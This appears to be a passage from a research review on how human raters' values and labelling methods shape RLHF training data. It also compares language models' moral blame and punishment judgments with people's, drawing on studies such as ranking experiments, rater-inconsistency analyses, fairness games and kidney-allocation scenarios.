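Braman, Kahan and Hoffman argue in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2010) that short descriptions produce agreement by settling in advance the questions that people disagree about in real cases. Those questions include whether a woman consented to sex and whether a man who shot someone had good reason to be afraid, and people's answers depend partly on their cultural values. Similarly, in the shop case, most people would rank "an employee stole 400 dollars" in about the same place. But if the employee says that the shop owed her 400 dollars in unpaid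 wages, some will say that she didn't steal anything.

Robinson, Jones and Kurzban replied in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (2010) that they had claimed agreement only about a core of wrongs and had never denied disagreement elsewhere. Their reply is fair, but this limit makes the finding less useful for predicting what people will say about a real dispute, where somebody usually contests the facts. The ranking studies still suggest that people share a rough order of seriousness once the facts are settled.

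People can agree much less about punishment when they have to set it in dollars than when they rate its severity on a scale. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein gave 899 Texans who were eligible for jury service descriptions of cases in which a company had injured someone. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, some rated how severely to punish it on the same scale, and others set punitive damages in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing twelve people at random and taking their median judgment. Two such juries would largely agree on which companies to punish most severely, with a correlation of almost 0.9, compared with about 0.4 for dollar awards.

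The proposed explanation is that a dollar scale has no top and no agreed reference points. A rating of 6 means "as severe as possible" to everybody, but each person has to decide whether that is 100,000 dollars or 50 million. Prison sentences have an upper limit, but Ruth and Dale might still both give the knifepoint robbery a 6 and choose very different sentences.

Unlike all of these questions, a preference comparison usually offers two answers about the same offence, so the rater doesn't have to rank it against others. Comparisons should therefore reveal differences in severity, but only for some pairs of answers. Suppose Ruth and Dale each choose the answer closest to their own view. If the options for the burglary are one year and three years, Ruth picks one and Dale picks three. If the options are five years and ten, they both pick five, although Ruth thinks both are outrageous. Raters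 who disagree tenfold about sentences could therefore agree on nearly every label in a set.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Asking raters only about the facts of each case, which a developer might do to avoid these difficulties, can lead to harsher verdicts. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed rule to turn raters' factual answers into verdicts, and found that these were harsher than the verdicts people gave when asked directly.

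The researchers invented four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. For example, the meal policy prohibited food high in sugar, and the dog code prohibited large dogs. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 items, which were photographs or, for the forum, short texts. They then recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and assigned them to different versions of the task.

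To collect descriptive labels, the researchers asked one group whether each of the three features was present in an item, without telling them there was a rule. If a participant ticked any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. A second group gave normative labels: they read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people judged every item in each version, which gave 40,000 judgments per version for each rule.

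Descriptive labels produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of the meals. That figure was 63% for meals on which the first group had disagreed among themselves, which were presumably the close calls.

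One possible reason for the gap is that the second group knew more about the situation, since an outfit may show too much skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore ran a third version, in which people learned what the judgment was for, such as deciding whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", before answering the factual questions. The gap remained. It also made no significant difference whether the second group gave a verdict before or after considering the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

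Part of the gap could still come from careless mistakes. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a participant ticked any of three features, so each question was another chance for a mistake. If people wrongly ticked each feature 5% of the time, they would wrongly condemn about 14% of innocent items. Such mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap, because the first group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Combining votes can't explain the gap. The researchers applied the rule to each participant's own answers, which rules out the paradox in which majorities on separate questions contradict the majority on the verdict.

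Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgment. Unlike a factual mistake, a mistaken verdict may harm someone. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the results neatly, because the gap was largest for meals and dogs and smaller for clothing, where participants could often see the person they were accusing.

The researchers also trained models on each set of labels, using one standard model for images and another for text. They tested all the models on new items with normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations that people didn't see. The drop in accuracy was as large as when the researchers made 20% to 40% of the training labels wrong or threw away between half and 95% of the data.

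The question a developer asks raters can therefore make a trained model harsher, even when the raters come from the same pool. However, these models were small classifiers that were not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also learned only whether an item broke a rule, not how anyone should respond. Participants might have reported more violations in the descriptive version and still recommended the same penalty.

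A company could easily run into this problem in the shop case by asking raters whether an employee took money without permission, then training its model to recommend dismissal whenever they say yes. If it instead asked whether she had broken the shop's rule against theft, some raters would probably say no if she had borrowed ten dollars for a bus and put it back the next morning.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

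People sometimes have no opinion for a good question to bring out, although everything so far assumes that they do. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next. He called such answers non-attitudes. The respondents had no real opinion but answered because someone had asked. In other cases people have relevant values but make up their minds on the spot, so the wording or order of the questions can change their answers.

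Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that both happen in the data that companies and researchers use for RLHF. They looked for raters who had judged the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. She probably had no strong opinion about the reply.

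In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words and compared each rater's two scores for each pair. The scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but they differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

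In PluriHarms, these inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people with firm opinions are stricter. A rater who gives nearly everything a score of 100 will look consistent because her scores have no room to vary above 100. She may have thought no harder than anyone else. Removing inconsistent raters would then partly mean removing people who use the middle of the scale, some of whom have good reasons for their scores.

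Companies would also find it hard to avoid hiring inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, political views and psychological measures predicted hardly any of the inconsistency. Inattention doesn't seem to explain it fully either, since inconsistency remained among raters who passed attention checks. A company could instead show raters a few cases twice, with different wording, and check whether their answers change.

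Nobody has done this with a large set of questions about punishment, and harm ratings are only a rough stand-in for answers to those questions. Many raters have presumably never considered what should happen to a 17-year-old who takes 400 dollars from a till, so some of their labels may depend on whether the manager writes "stole" or "took". Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. In PluriHarms, removing them raised the average harm score, so a company that did so only to clean up its data might end up with a stricter model.

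## Do raters' labels carry these differences, and does training pass them on?

Raters' backgrounds and values affect their labels, at least when they judge whether a text is offensive or toxic. Researchers have also trained small language models on different groups' ratings and found that the models behave slightly differently. But these researchers did not ask raters what a wrongdoer deserves, so their results apply to the shop manager's advice only by analogy. The size of any effect in a real chatbot depends partly on who the raters are, and companies have published little about that.

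### Who does the rating

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents of five AI companies for facts about their raters. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had each described the people who rated their early models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% in Southeast Asia, 17% in the United States | All in the United States |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
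| Undergraduate or master's degree | 90% | More than 70% |

Chalkidis reports no figures on politics for either pool.

The two companies also picked raters differently. OpenAI preferred applicants who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Anthropic did not screen for agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Screening for agreement could unintentionally make raters' attitudes more uniform. For example, if the researchers would let the 17-year-old off with a warning, an applicant who would call the police would seem less reliable as a rater.

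Companies have disclosed less since then. Chalkidis found no information about the raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models up to GPT-5. Anthropic says only, in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. For the first Gemini, Google wrote that it considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" projects, but it isn't clear whether these included preference comparisons.

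Academic datasets can be just as vague about their raters. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) collected no demographic data on its raters. It cited 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole, when 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Those figures are a poor guide to who labelled one dataset years later.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did ask raters about their politics. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. They aimed for a politically even pool, but 54% of the raters called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 27% centrist, and 19% conservative or rather conservative, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). A company that doesn't try to balance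 its raters' politics could easily end up with a more lopsided pool.

### How much a lopsided pool could matter

Pew's death penalty figures give a rough idea of how much a pool's politics could matter. Imagine a company whose raters are all American, 80% of them Democrats and 20% Republicans. In the July 2026 poll, as Oliphant and Cerda report, 51% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans favoured the death penalty for murder. If the raters are typical of their parties, support in the pool is

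0.80 × 51% + 0.20 × 84% = 57.6%,

or about 58%, compared with 66% of all adults. So a large political imbalance lowers support by only 8 points, and most of the pool is still in favour. The American raters in Ali and colleagues' sample included 281 Democrats and 193 Republicans. The same calculation for those two groups gives 64%, which is almost the national figure.

In a small pool of raters, chance could shift the average attitude toward punishment as much as politics could. Forty contractors worked on InstructGPT. If a company picked that many Americans at random, the share who support the death penalty would differ from the national figure by 8 percentage points or more roughly three times in ten.

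The gap could be larger than 8 points in a real labelling task. Raters tend to have degrees, and only 40% of Democrats with at least a bachelor's degree favour the death penalty. If everyone in the 80/20 pool had a degree, support would be about 49%, 17 points below the national figure. A few raters may also do much of the labelling. Anthropic hired its most prolific workers in 2022, and if the busiest raters are lenient, the labels will be more lenient than the pool.

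The gap could also be smaller or disappear, because raters of both parties may follow the same instructions or choose the clearer answer. They may also, like Ruth and Dale, disagree strongly about severity but still pick the same option.

The calculation also relies on views about executing murderers, and Democrats and Republicans may differ less about the theft of 400 dollars from a till. These party differences don't apply to some rater pools, since most of the people who rated for OpenAI in 2022 lived outside the United States.

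### Which raters give which labels

Researchers have good evidence that people from different places label the same texts differently. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 social media comments each, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The participants then answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care for others, authority and purity.

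Raters in the Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4. Raters in Oceania and those in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam each gave the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status.

These differences are much smaller than those between individual raters, which accounted for 39.5% of the variation in scores. Country accounted for 2.9% and region for another 0.7%. A rater's country or region therefore poorly predicts her scores, just as party poorly predicts a person's view of the death penalty.

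Davani and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography. Moral values explain only part of the 39.5%, which includes everything that makes one person's scores higher than another's, such as a habit of avoiding the top of the scale. Raters who were a full point above their country's average on care, a large difference on a five-point scale, gave scores 0.14 higher. For purity, the difference was 0.05. The estimated effect of a country's average level of care was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

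Still, concerns similar to care and purity also predicted harsher punishment in Silver's survey, so a rater who marks more comments as offensive may also be one who would give a mugger a longer sentence. This is a guess, because the two studies used separate groups of people and neither asked for both kinds of judgment.

Clear instructions reduce such differences without removing them. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in that half but still significant. Cleaning the data can also remove more labels from some groups than from others. *D3CODE* (2024), the paper in which Davani and colleagues present the dataset, reports that raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. The researchers dropped those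 answers.

Raters also bring in concerns that their instructions leave out. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge the safety of 1,000 AI-generated images and invited comments. The guidelines influenced both which images people flagged and the moral reasons they gave, but people also objected to images out of disgust or distress that the official categories did not cover. The comments themselves are better evidence for this than the researchers' counts of moral reasons, which came from a language model that found only 20% of the purity-related posts in a test set. A third of the raters left no comments, so those who did may not be typical.

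*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a model that learns each rater's leanings in labeling the moral content of texts. Some raters often saw vice or virtue, while others mostly marked moral content as absent. The model worked about as well when the learned leanings were replaced with a record of how often each rater used each label. A developer could therefore identify a rater's general leaning from her past labels, without asking about her politics.

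A task more like the shop case provides evidence on the other side. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read short scenarios and picked the preferable of two actions, with ten people judging each scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. Perhaps groups that disagree about how offensive a comment is agree more about what someone should do. But the comparison did not include political groups, and averages over many scenarios can hide differences. If older raters were stricter about lateness and younger ones about rudeness, the two groups could have the same average.

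### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues compared raters' labels and also trained models on them. Each of the 1,095 raters read five prompts with a model's answers. For each answer, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, gender-stereotyped, and helpful, which produced 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, so many were unpleasant. To vary the answers further, the researchers told the model to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

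About three people rated each answer, and they gave differing ratings 85% of the time. Seven differences between groups were statistically significant:

| Rating | Groups compared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men with women | 0.82 |
| Gender-stereotyped | Men with women | 0.79 |
| Sensitive and open | Conservatives with liberals | 1.28 |
| Sensitive and open | Black with White raters | 1.58 |
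| Emotionally aware | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 |
| Emotionally aware | Black with White raters | 1.44 |
| Helpful | Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 0.59 |

An odds ratio below 1 means the group named first gave lower ratings. Ali and colleagues describe the odds ratio of 0.82 for toxicity as men rating answers 18% less toxic, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, that ratio would mean about 45% of men did.

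Raters' politics made no significant difference to their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness, and living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. The researchers tested 70 differences, so three or four would probably look significant by chance, and the two significant political differences are among the less secure. Raters also disagreed within each group. On toxicity, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

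The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small open models on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimisation. They compared liberals with conservatives and White with Black raters on emotional awareness, and women with men on toxicity. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the copies' answers.

Model copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher (out of 100) on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Copies trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on Black raters' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. All three differences were significant across the seven models.

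Conservatives gave answers higher marks for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Generous marking alone can't explain this, because direct preference optimisation learns from which of two answers has the higher rating. If conservatives had given every answer an extra point, the same answers would still have come out ahead. The groups must also have differed in which answers they preferred, or the models differed for some other reason. Similarly, a rater who thinks every suggested penalty for the employee is too mild won't affect a model trained on comparisons unless she also picks harsher answers than other raters do.

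These results have two limitations. GPT-4o-mini may have scored emotional awareness by a standard closer to liberals' than to conservatives', in which case conservatives might have scored the copies differently. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but on only 50 answers. Also, all seven models were trained on data from the same people. If the conservatives in this sample were unusual, all seven models would reflect that, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

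Even at face value, the effect is small. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as emotionally aware or not, so a difference of 4.9 points means about one answer in twenty was marked differently. If switching from conservative to liberal raters had an effect of the same size on advice about theft, about one shop manager in twenty would get a different recommendation. Real pools of raters are mixed, so the effect should be smaller still. If it grows in proportion to a group's share of the pool, raising the share of liberals from 50% to 80% would change about 1.5 answers in a hundred.

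Training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change the copies' emotional awareness. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that harshness about theft could spread to advice about plagiarism. But harshness might spread more easily between those two topics, because they call for the same kind of judgment, whereas toxicity and emotional awareness are different qualities of an answer.

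### What developers do with disagreement

How the researchers handled disagreement made more difference than which group did the rating. Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Fall in toxicity (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
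| Use the most common rating | 15.8 |
| Pick one rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

Keeping only unanimous cases may have done poorly partly because it left so little data. Raters disagreed so often that only about one answer in seven remained, so the poor result may be weak evidence about consensus itself. The amount of data doesn't explain why majority voting did so much worse than averaging, though, since both leave one rating per answer. With three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking a rater at random. An average,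 by contrast, still reflects a dissenter's rating.

Coarser scales also lost information. When the researchers reduced the same five-point ratings to agree or disagree, toxicity fell by 19.8 points instead of 24.2. The training method mattered more. When they trained models to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware, direct preference optimisation cut toxicity by 15.9 points, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO cut it by only 2.0. A developer using a weak method might therefore pass on little of the raters' attitudes, whether harsh or lenient.

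These results don't show which treatment would make advice about crime harsher. Raters in the experiment judged toxicity, and all five treatments made the models less toxic. If raters were judging punishment, some would favour dismissal and others a warning, so the choice of treatment could determine whether the model becomes harsher or more lenient, as well as by how much.

### When a group's model doesn't fit the group

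An earlier study, *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Dorner and colleagues, 2024), gives some reason to doubt that training makes a model represent its raters. Its 1,000 participants read pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as women and men, and said whether they thought it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. They also guessed what the average American would say.

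People's own opinions varied with age and education. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high school education as for graduates. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly, but independents were less willing than Democrats to accept it. A company that balanced its raters between the two main parties would have missed the difference among independents.

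The researchers then trained small classifiers on each group's labels and tested how well they predicted the labels of each group. For politics, the accuracy was as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Trained on labels from | Tested on Democrats (%) | Tested on independents (%) | Tested on Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57.7 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Independents | 57.5 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
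| Republicans | 58.0 | 63.8 | 58.9 |

The classifier trained on Republicans predicted Republicans' labels no better than the one trained on Democrats. All three classifiers did best on independents, whose labels seem to have been easier to predict. The result was similar for most other groups. For instance, classifiers trained on people under 38 predicted older people's labels better than classifiers trained on older people did. The clear exceptions were White people and people under 38, whose labels were best predicted by classifiers trained on their own group.

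This is a weak test of whether attitudes pass through training. The researchers had too few personal opinions to train on, so they used the guesses about the average American, and two people with opposite views can make the same guess. The classifiers were also not much better than chance, so they can't have learned much about their raters in particular. The groups' classifiers did differ significantly in overall accuracy by gender, race and age, so the source of the labels had some effect, but it is hard to interpret.

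The results of Lerner and colleagues are compatible with those of Ali and colleagues. Ali and colleagues measured whether models trained on different groups behave differently, while Lerner and colleagues measured whether a model predicts its own group best. A chatbot trained by lenient raters could be a little more lenient than others and still predict poorly what those raters would say about a particular theft.

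Lerner and colleagues also found that training on every label worked better than training on majority votes. They combined the classifiers by giving each group's classifier one vote. The combined classifier did significantly better than a single classifier trained on all the labels for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party, and significantly worse for none.

### From offensive comments to punishment

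For punishment, both steps of the argument, from attitude to label and from label to model, are inferred from research on other subjects. The evidence that raters' values affect their labels comes mostly from studies of offensive language and harmful images. The evidence that group differences remain after training comes from studies of toxicity and emotional awareness in small models. To test either step directly, researchers would need labels about blame or punishment from raters whose punitiveness they had measured.

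*MFTCXplain* (2025) provides unusually detailed information about the people who labelled moral content and hate speech in several languages, covering their political ideology, religion, personality and moral values. But the raters didn't judge what anyone deserves, and in each of three languages, including English, a single person labelled all the texts. If the English labels were stricter than the Italian ones, nobody could tell whether politics, language or one person's temperament was the cause.

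The analogy might understate the effect. People may hold firmer and more opposed views about punishing a thief than about whether a chatbot's answer was emotionally aware, so their ratings should reflect those views more reliably. The analogy might also overstate the effect, because raters judging toxicity report their own reactions, while raters comparing answers to a shop manager's question can also judge whether the practical details are right. A rater may choose the answer that explains employment law correctly, whatever she thinks the employee deserves.

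Ali and colleagues' data happens to include at least one answer about punishment. In a sample exchange in the extended version, a user asks what the model thinks of a man who killed a little girl, and the model's answer is that he should be castrated and buried alive. The prompt was in the study because it mentions a girl. Of the answers that raters called emotionally aware, the same raters also called 21% toxic, and a rater who shared the user's anger could reasonably have called this one both. Someone training a model for emotional awareness might therefore reward a call for torture without asking raters about punishment.

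## Do models blame and punish ordinary wrongdoing more than people do?

Models are harsher than people in some experiments and more lenient in others. Recent models rate acts about as wrong as people do, but differ more from people on what should happen next. Models recommend more confrontation than people do over everyday misbehaviour, but are much less willing to count smoking against a patient when a doctor has only one kidney to give. These experiments compare finished models with people, so they can't show whether raters caused any of the differences.

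### Calling an act wrong

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, asked 727 Americans to rate short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and gave the same 144 scenarios to four models. The models' ratings closely tracked people's average ratings, with correlations from 0.93 for the old GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. On the half of the scenarios taken from earlier research, GPT-3.5 was about 0.4 points harsher than people, while GPT-5 was neither harsher nor milder overall. On the other half, newly written by the researchers, none of the models was significantly harsher or milder than people.

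The correlations are less impressive than they look because, as with rankings of crimes, it is easy to agree on a list that runs from kind acts to cruel ones. GPT-5's ratings were also typically about a point above or below the human average, but these errors cancelled out.

A second comparison gives a similar result for the larger models. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 examples of everyday misbehaviour, such as a man who wears his brother's underwear or a worker who takes credit for a colleague's work. They asked 871 people recruited through Prolific to judge three examples each, and put the same questions to six models. People considered 73% of the situations morally wrong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave ratings similar to people's, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated the acts as less wrong. Three smaller open models (ones that anyone can download) rated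 them as more wrong than people did.

So if a manager asks one of the larger models whether it was wrong to take $400 from the till, there is little reason to expect an unusually severe answer.

### Deciding what should follow

Rai and colleagues also asked how an observer would react to the misbehaviour, and how the observer should react. The options were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away, praise the act or celebrate it. People's answers depended heavily on how well the observer knew the wrongdoer:

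| Observer | Do nothing (%) | Confront, verbally or physically (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22 | 35 |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38 | 12.5 |
| Stranger | 60 | 8 |

The models chose gossip and verbal confrontation too often. The open models overestimated gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by as much as 66%. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint. The three commercial models and one of the open ones did respond to social distance, shifting towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

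The open models also predicted too much anger and disgust from observers, and the commercial ones predicted too much contempt from acquaintances and strangers. In people's answers, the chance that an observer would act rose gradually with the strength of the emotion, but several models predicted that action was close to certain even when the emotion was moderate.

Not all of this is evidence that models are cruel, because Rai and colleagues count verbal confrontation as a sanction. Even Answer B in the shop case, with its repayment and warning, begins with the manager confronting the employee. A model that prefers talking to her over saying nothing might be milder than a manager who calls the police. The human answers are also forecasts of other people's behaviour, and the researchers note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If so, the models differ even more from what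 observers do.

Models were also harsher than people in a fairness game where the only way to punish a player was to wipe out their earnings. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults, most of them young, play 60 rounds each. Participants watched one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10 in the divider's favour. They had 10 points of their own, and could keep them all or spend between 0 and 9 of them to punish the divider. Four models then played the same game 1,017 times each, and each time the researchers gave the model one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores.

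The models punished far more often than people did. Their odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 40% of rounds, o3-mini would punish in about 89% and DeepSeek-R1 in about 97%. People punished more as the division became less equal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high.

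The only penalty took everything, so an observer who thought a 16–14 split deserved a two-point fine couldn't choose one. But people had the same two options, so this doesn't explain why the models chose punishment more often. The cost is a more likely explanation. People gave up real money to punish, though very little (10 points were worth about one and a half US cents), and punished less when it cost more. The models had no money at stake and were less sensitive to the price. GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price rose.

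A chatbot advising the shop manager also loses nothing if the employee is dismissed, while the manager has to find and train a replacement. The result is a reason to check whether a model's advice takes such consequences into account, although all four models in this experiment are now outdated.

### Responsible, but not at fault

Models were more lenient than people about whether a patient should lose out on medical treatment because of his past behaviour. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, eight of them from 2026, and ran seven of the 12 both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The cases and the human answers came from an earlier experiment about kidney transplants. Two patients need the same kidney and are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs. One version of the cases also included an unhealthy diet.

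The average answers were as follows, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement:

| Statement | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour | 1–5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| B is responsible for the organ failure | 1–5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney | 1–5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| It is B's own fault that B did not get the kidney | 1–7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |
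| Deciding by B's behaviour would be unfair | 1–7 | 5.61 | 3.90 |

The models agreed with people about responsibility for the behaviour and came close on the next two questions, but they differed by more than a standard deviation on fault. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, who had no bad habit, while the models chose to decide at random 82.6% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to accept the word "fault" than the word "responsible". The table can't establish this, because its last two statements come from a different version of the story. In that version, Patient B has given up the habit and has the same prospects as Patient A, and whether B could have known about the risk also varies.

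The models' fault ratings depended heavily on what B knew. They averaged 3.82 when B knew that the habit could cause kidney failure, and 1.45 when B neither knew nor had easy access to that information. People's ratings hardly changed. So about half of the gap in fault comes from the models excusing ignorance, and a gap of roughly one point remains even when B knew. If the 17-year-old had honestly believed that staff could borrow from the till until payday, a model might excuse her more readily than most people would.

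The preference for a random choice is fairly robust. It also appeared in cases about lung cancer and hip surgery, and when the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin". When they asked each question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%, which is still about twice the human rate. Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always gave the kidney to Patient A, which made it less forgiving than people.

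The result is weak evidence that models would be lenient toward an employee who steals from a shop. Smoking isn't wrongdoing in the way that theft is, and a doctor who passes over a smoker may not mean to punish him. The patient who isn't chosen will also probably die within a year. Someone could refuse to let a patient die because of a habit and still want a thief dismissed.

A strict preference for equal treatment may explain the models' behaviour in both the points game, where they punished almost any departure from an equal split, and the kidney cases, where they gave both patients an equal chance. Such a preference looks harsh when somebody has taken too much and lenient when somebody is about to lose out. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments used different models, and it doesn't explain why models recommend confronting people over bad manners. If it is right, a model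 might give harsher advice about the till to a manager who mentions that the last person caught stealing lost her job than to one who mentions that the last person got a warning.

### Who tells the story

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conflict are part of it. A model that favours the user would judge them leniently and the other person harshly. The shop manager would hear that dismissal is reasonable, while the employee, asking separately, would hear that the manager overreacted.

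On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these stories to seven models and compared their verdicts with Reddit's, taken from the comment with the most net votes. Besides the two verdicts in the table, the models could blame both sides, blame neither or ask for more information.

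| Judge | Only the storyteller at fault (%) | Only the other side at fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redditors | 17 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4 | 12.7 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3 | 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3 | 86.9 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7 | 60.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2 | 1 |

Redditors sided with the storyteller about three times in four, perhaps because people tell their own stories sympathetically or because those who post are often in the right. The models showed no common tendency to flatter the user. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with the storyteller 10 to 12 percentage points more often than Redditors did, but GPT-3.5 did so much less often, and Llama 2 blamed the storyteller in almost every case. Mistral mostly blamed both sides or neither.

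GPT-4's totals are close to the human ones, but its verdicts on individual stories often differed from Reddit's, with agreement of only 0.34 out of a possible 1. In one story, a teenager with social anxiety asked her sibling to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, and the sibling refused. The top comment blamed the sibling for treating an urgent need as a chance to teach a lesson. GPT-4 blamed nobody and Claude Haiku praised the sibling for encouraging independence, both missing the urgency of the request.

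The Reddit verdicts are an odd standard, since voters choose a single comment and nobody knows who the voters are. The researchers also told the models to act as judges and pick one of the forum's verdicts. Without that instruction, a chatbot in an ordinary conversation may be more likely to reassure. More importantly, all seven models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would treat the manager or the employee.

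### Older and newer models

Model age partly explains the conflicting results, but newer models aren't always milder. GPT-3.5 rated some acts more harshly than people did, while GPT-5 did not. On Reddit's disputes, GPT-4 was closer to the human totals than GPT-3.5 was. But in the game about unfair splits, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers used punished more often than GPT-3.5, despite coming out 16 months later.

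A model's size may matter as much as its age. Small open models gave the most extreme results on Reddit's disputes and also overestimated wrongness in the study by Rai and colleagues. But on the kidney question, the more capable models' answers differed more from people's. When Hosseini and colleagues repeated the question with five models and asked for or recorded their reasons, the lightweight models chose at random in 72% of cases and the most advanced ones in 98%.

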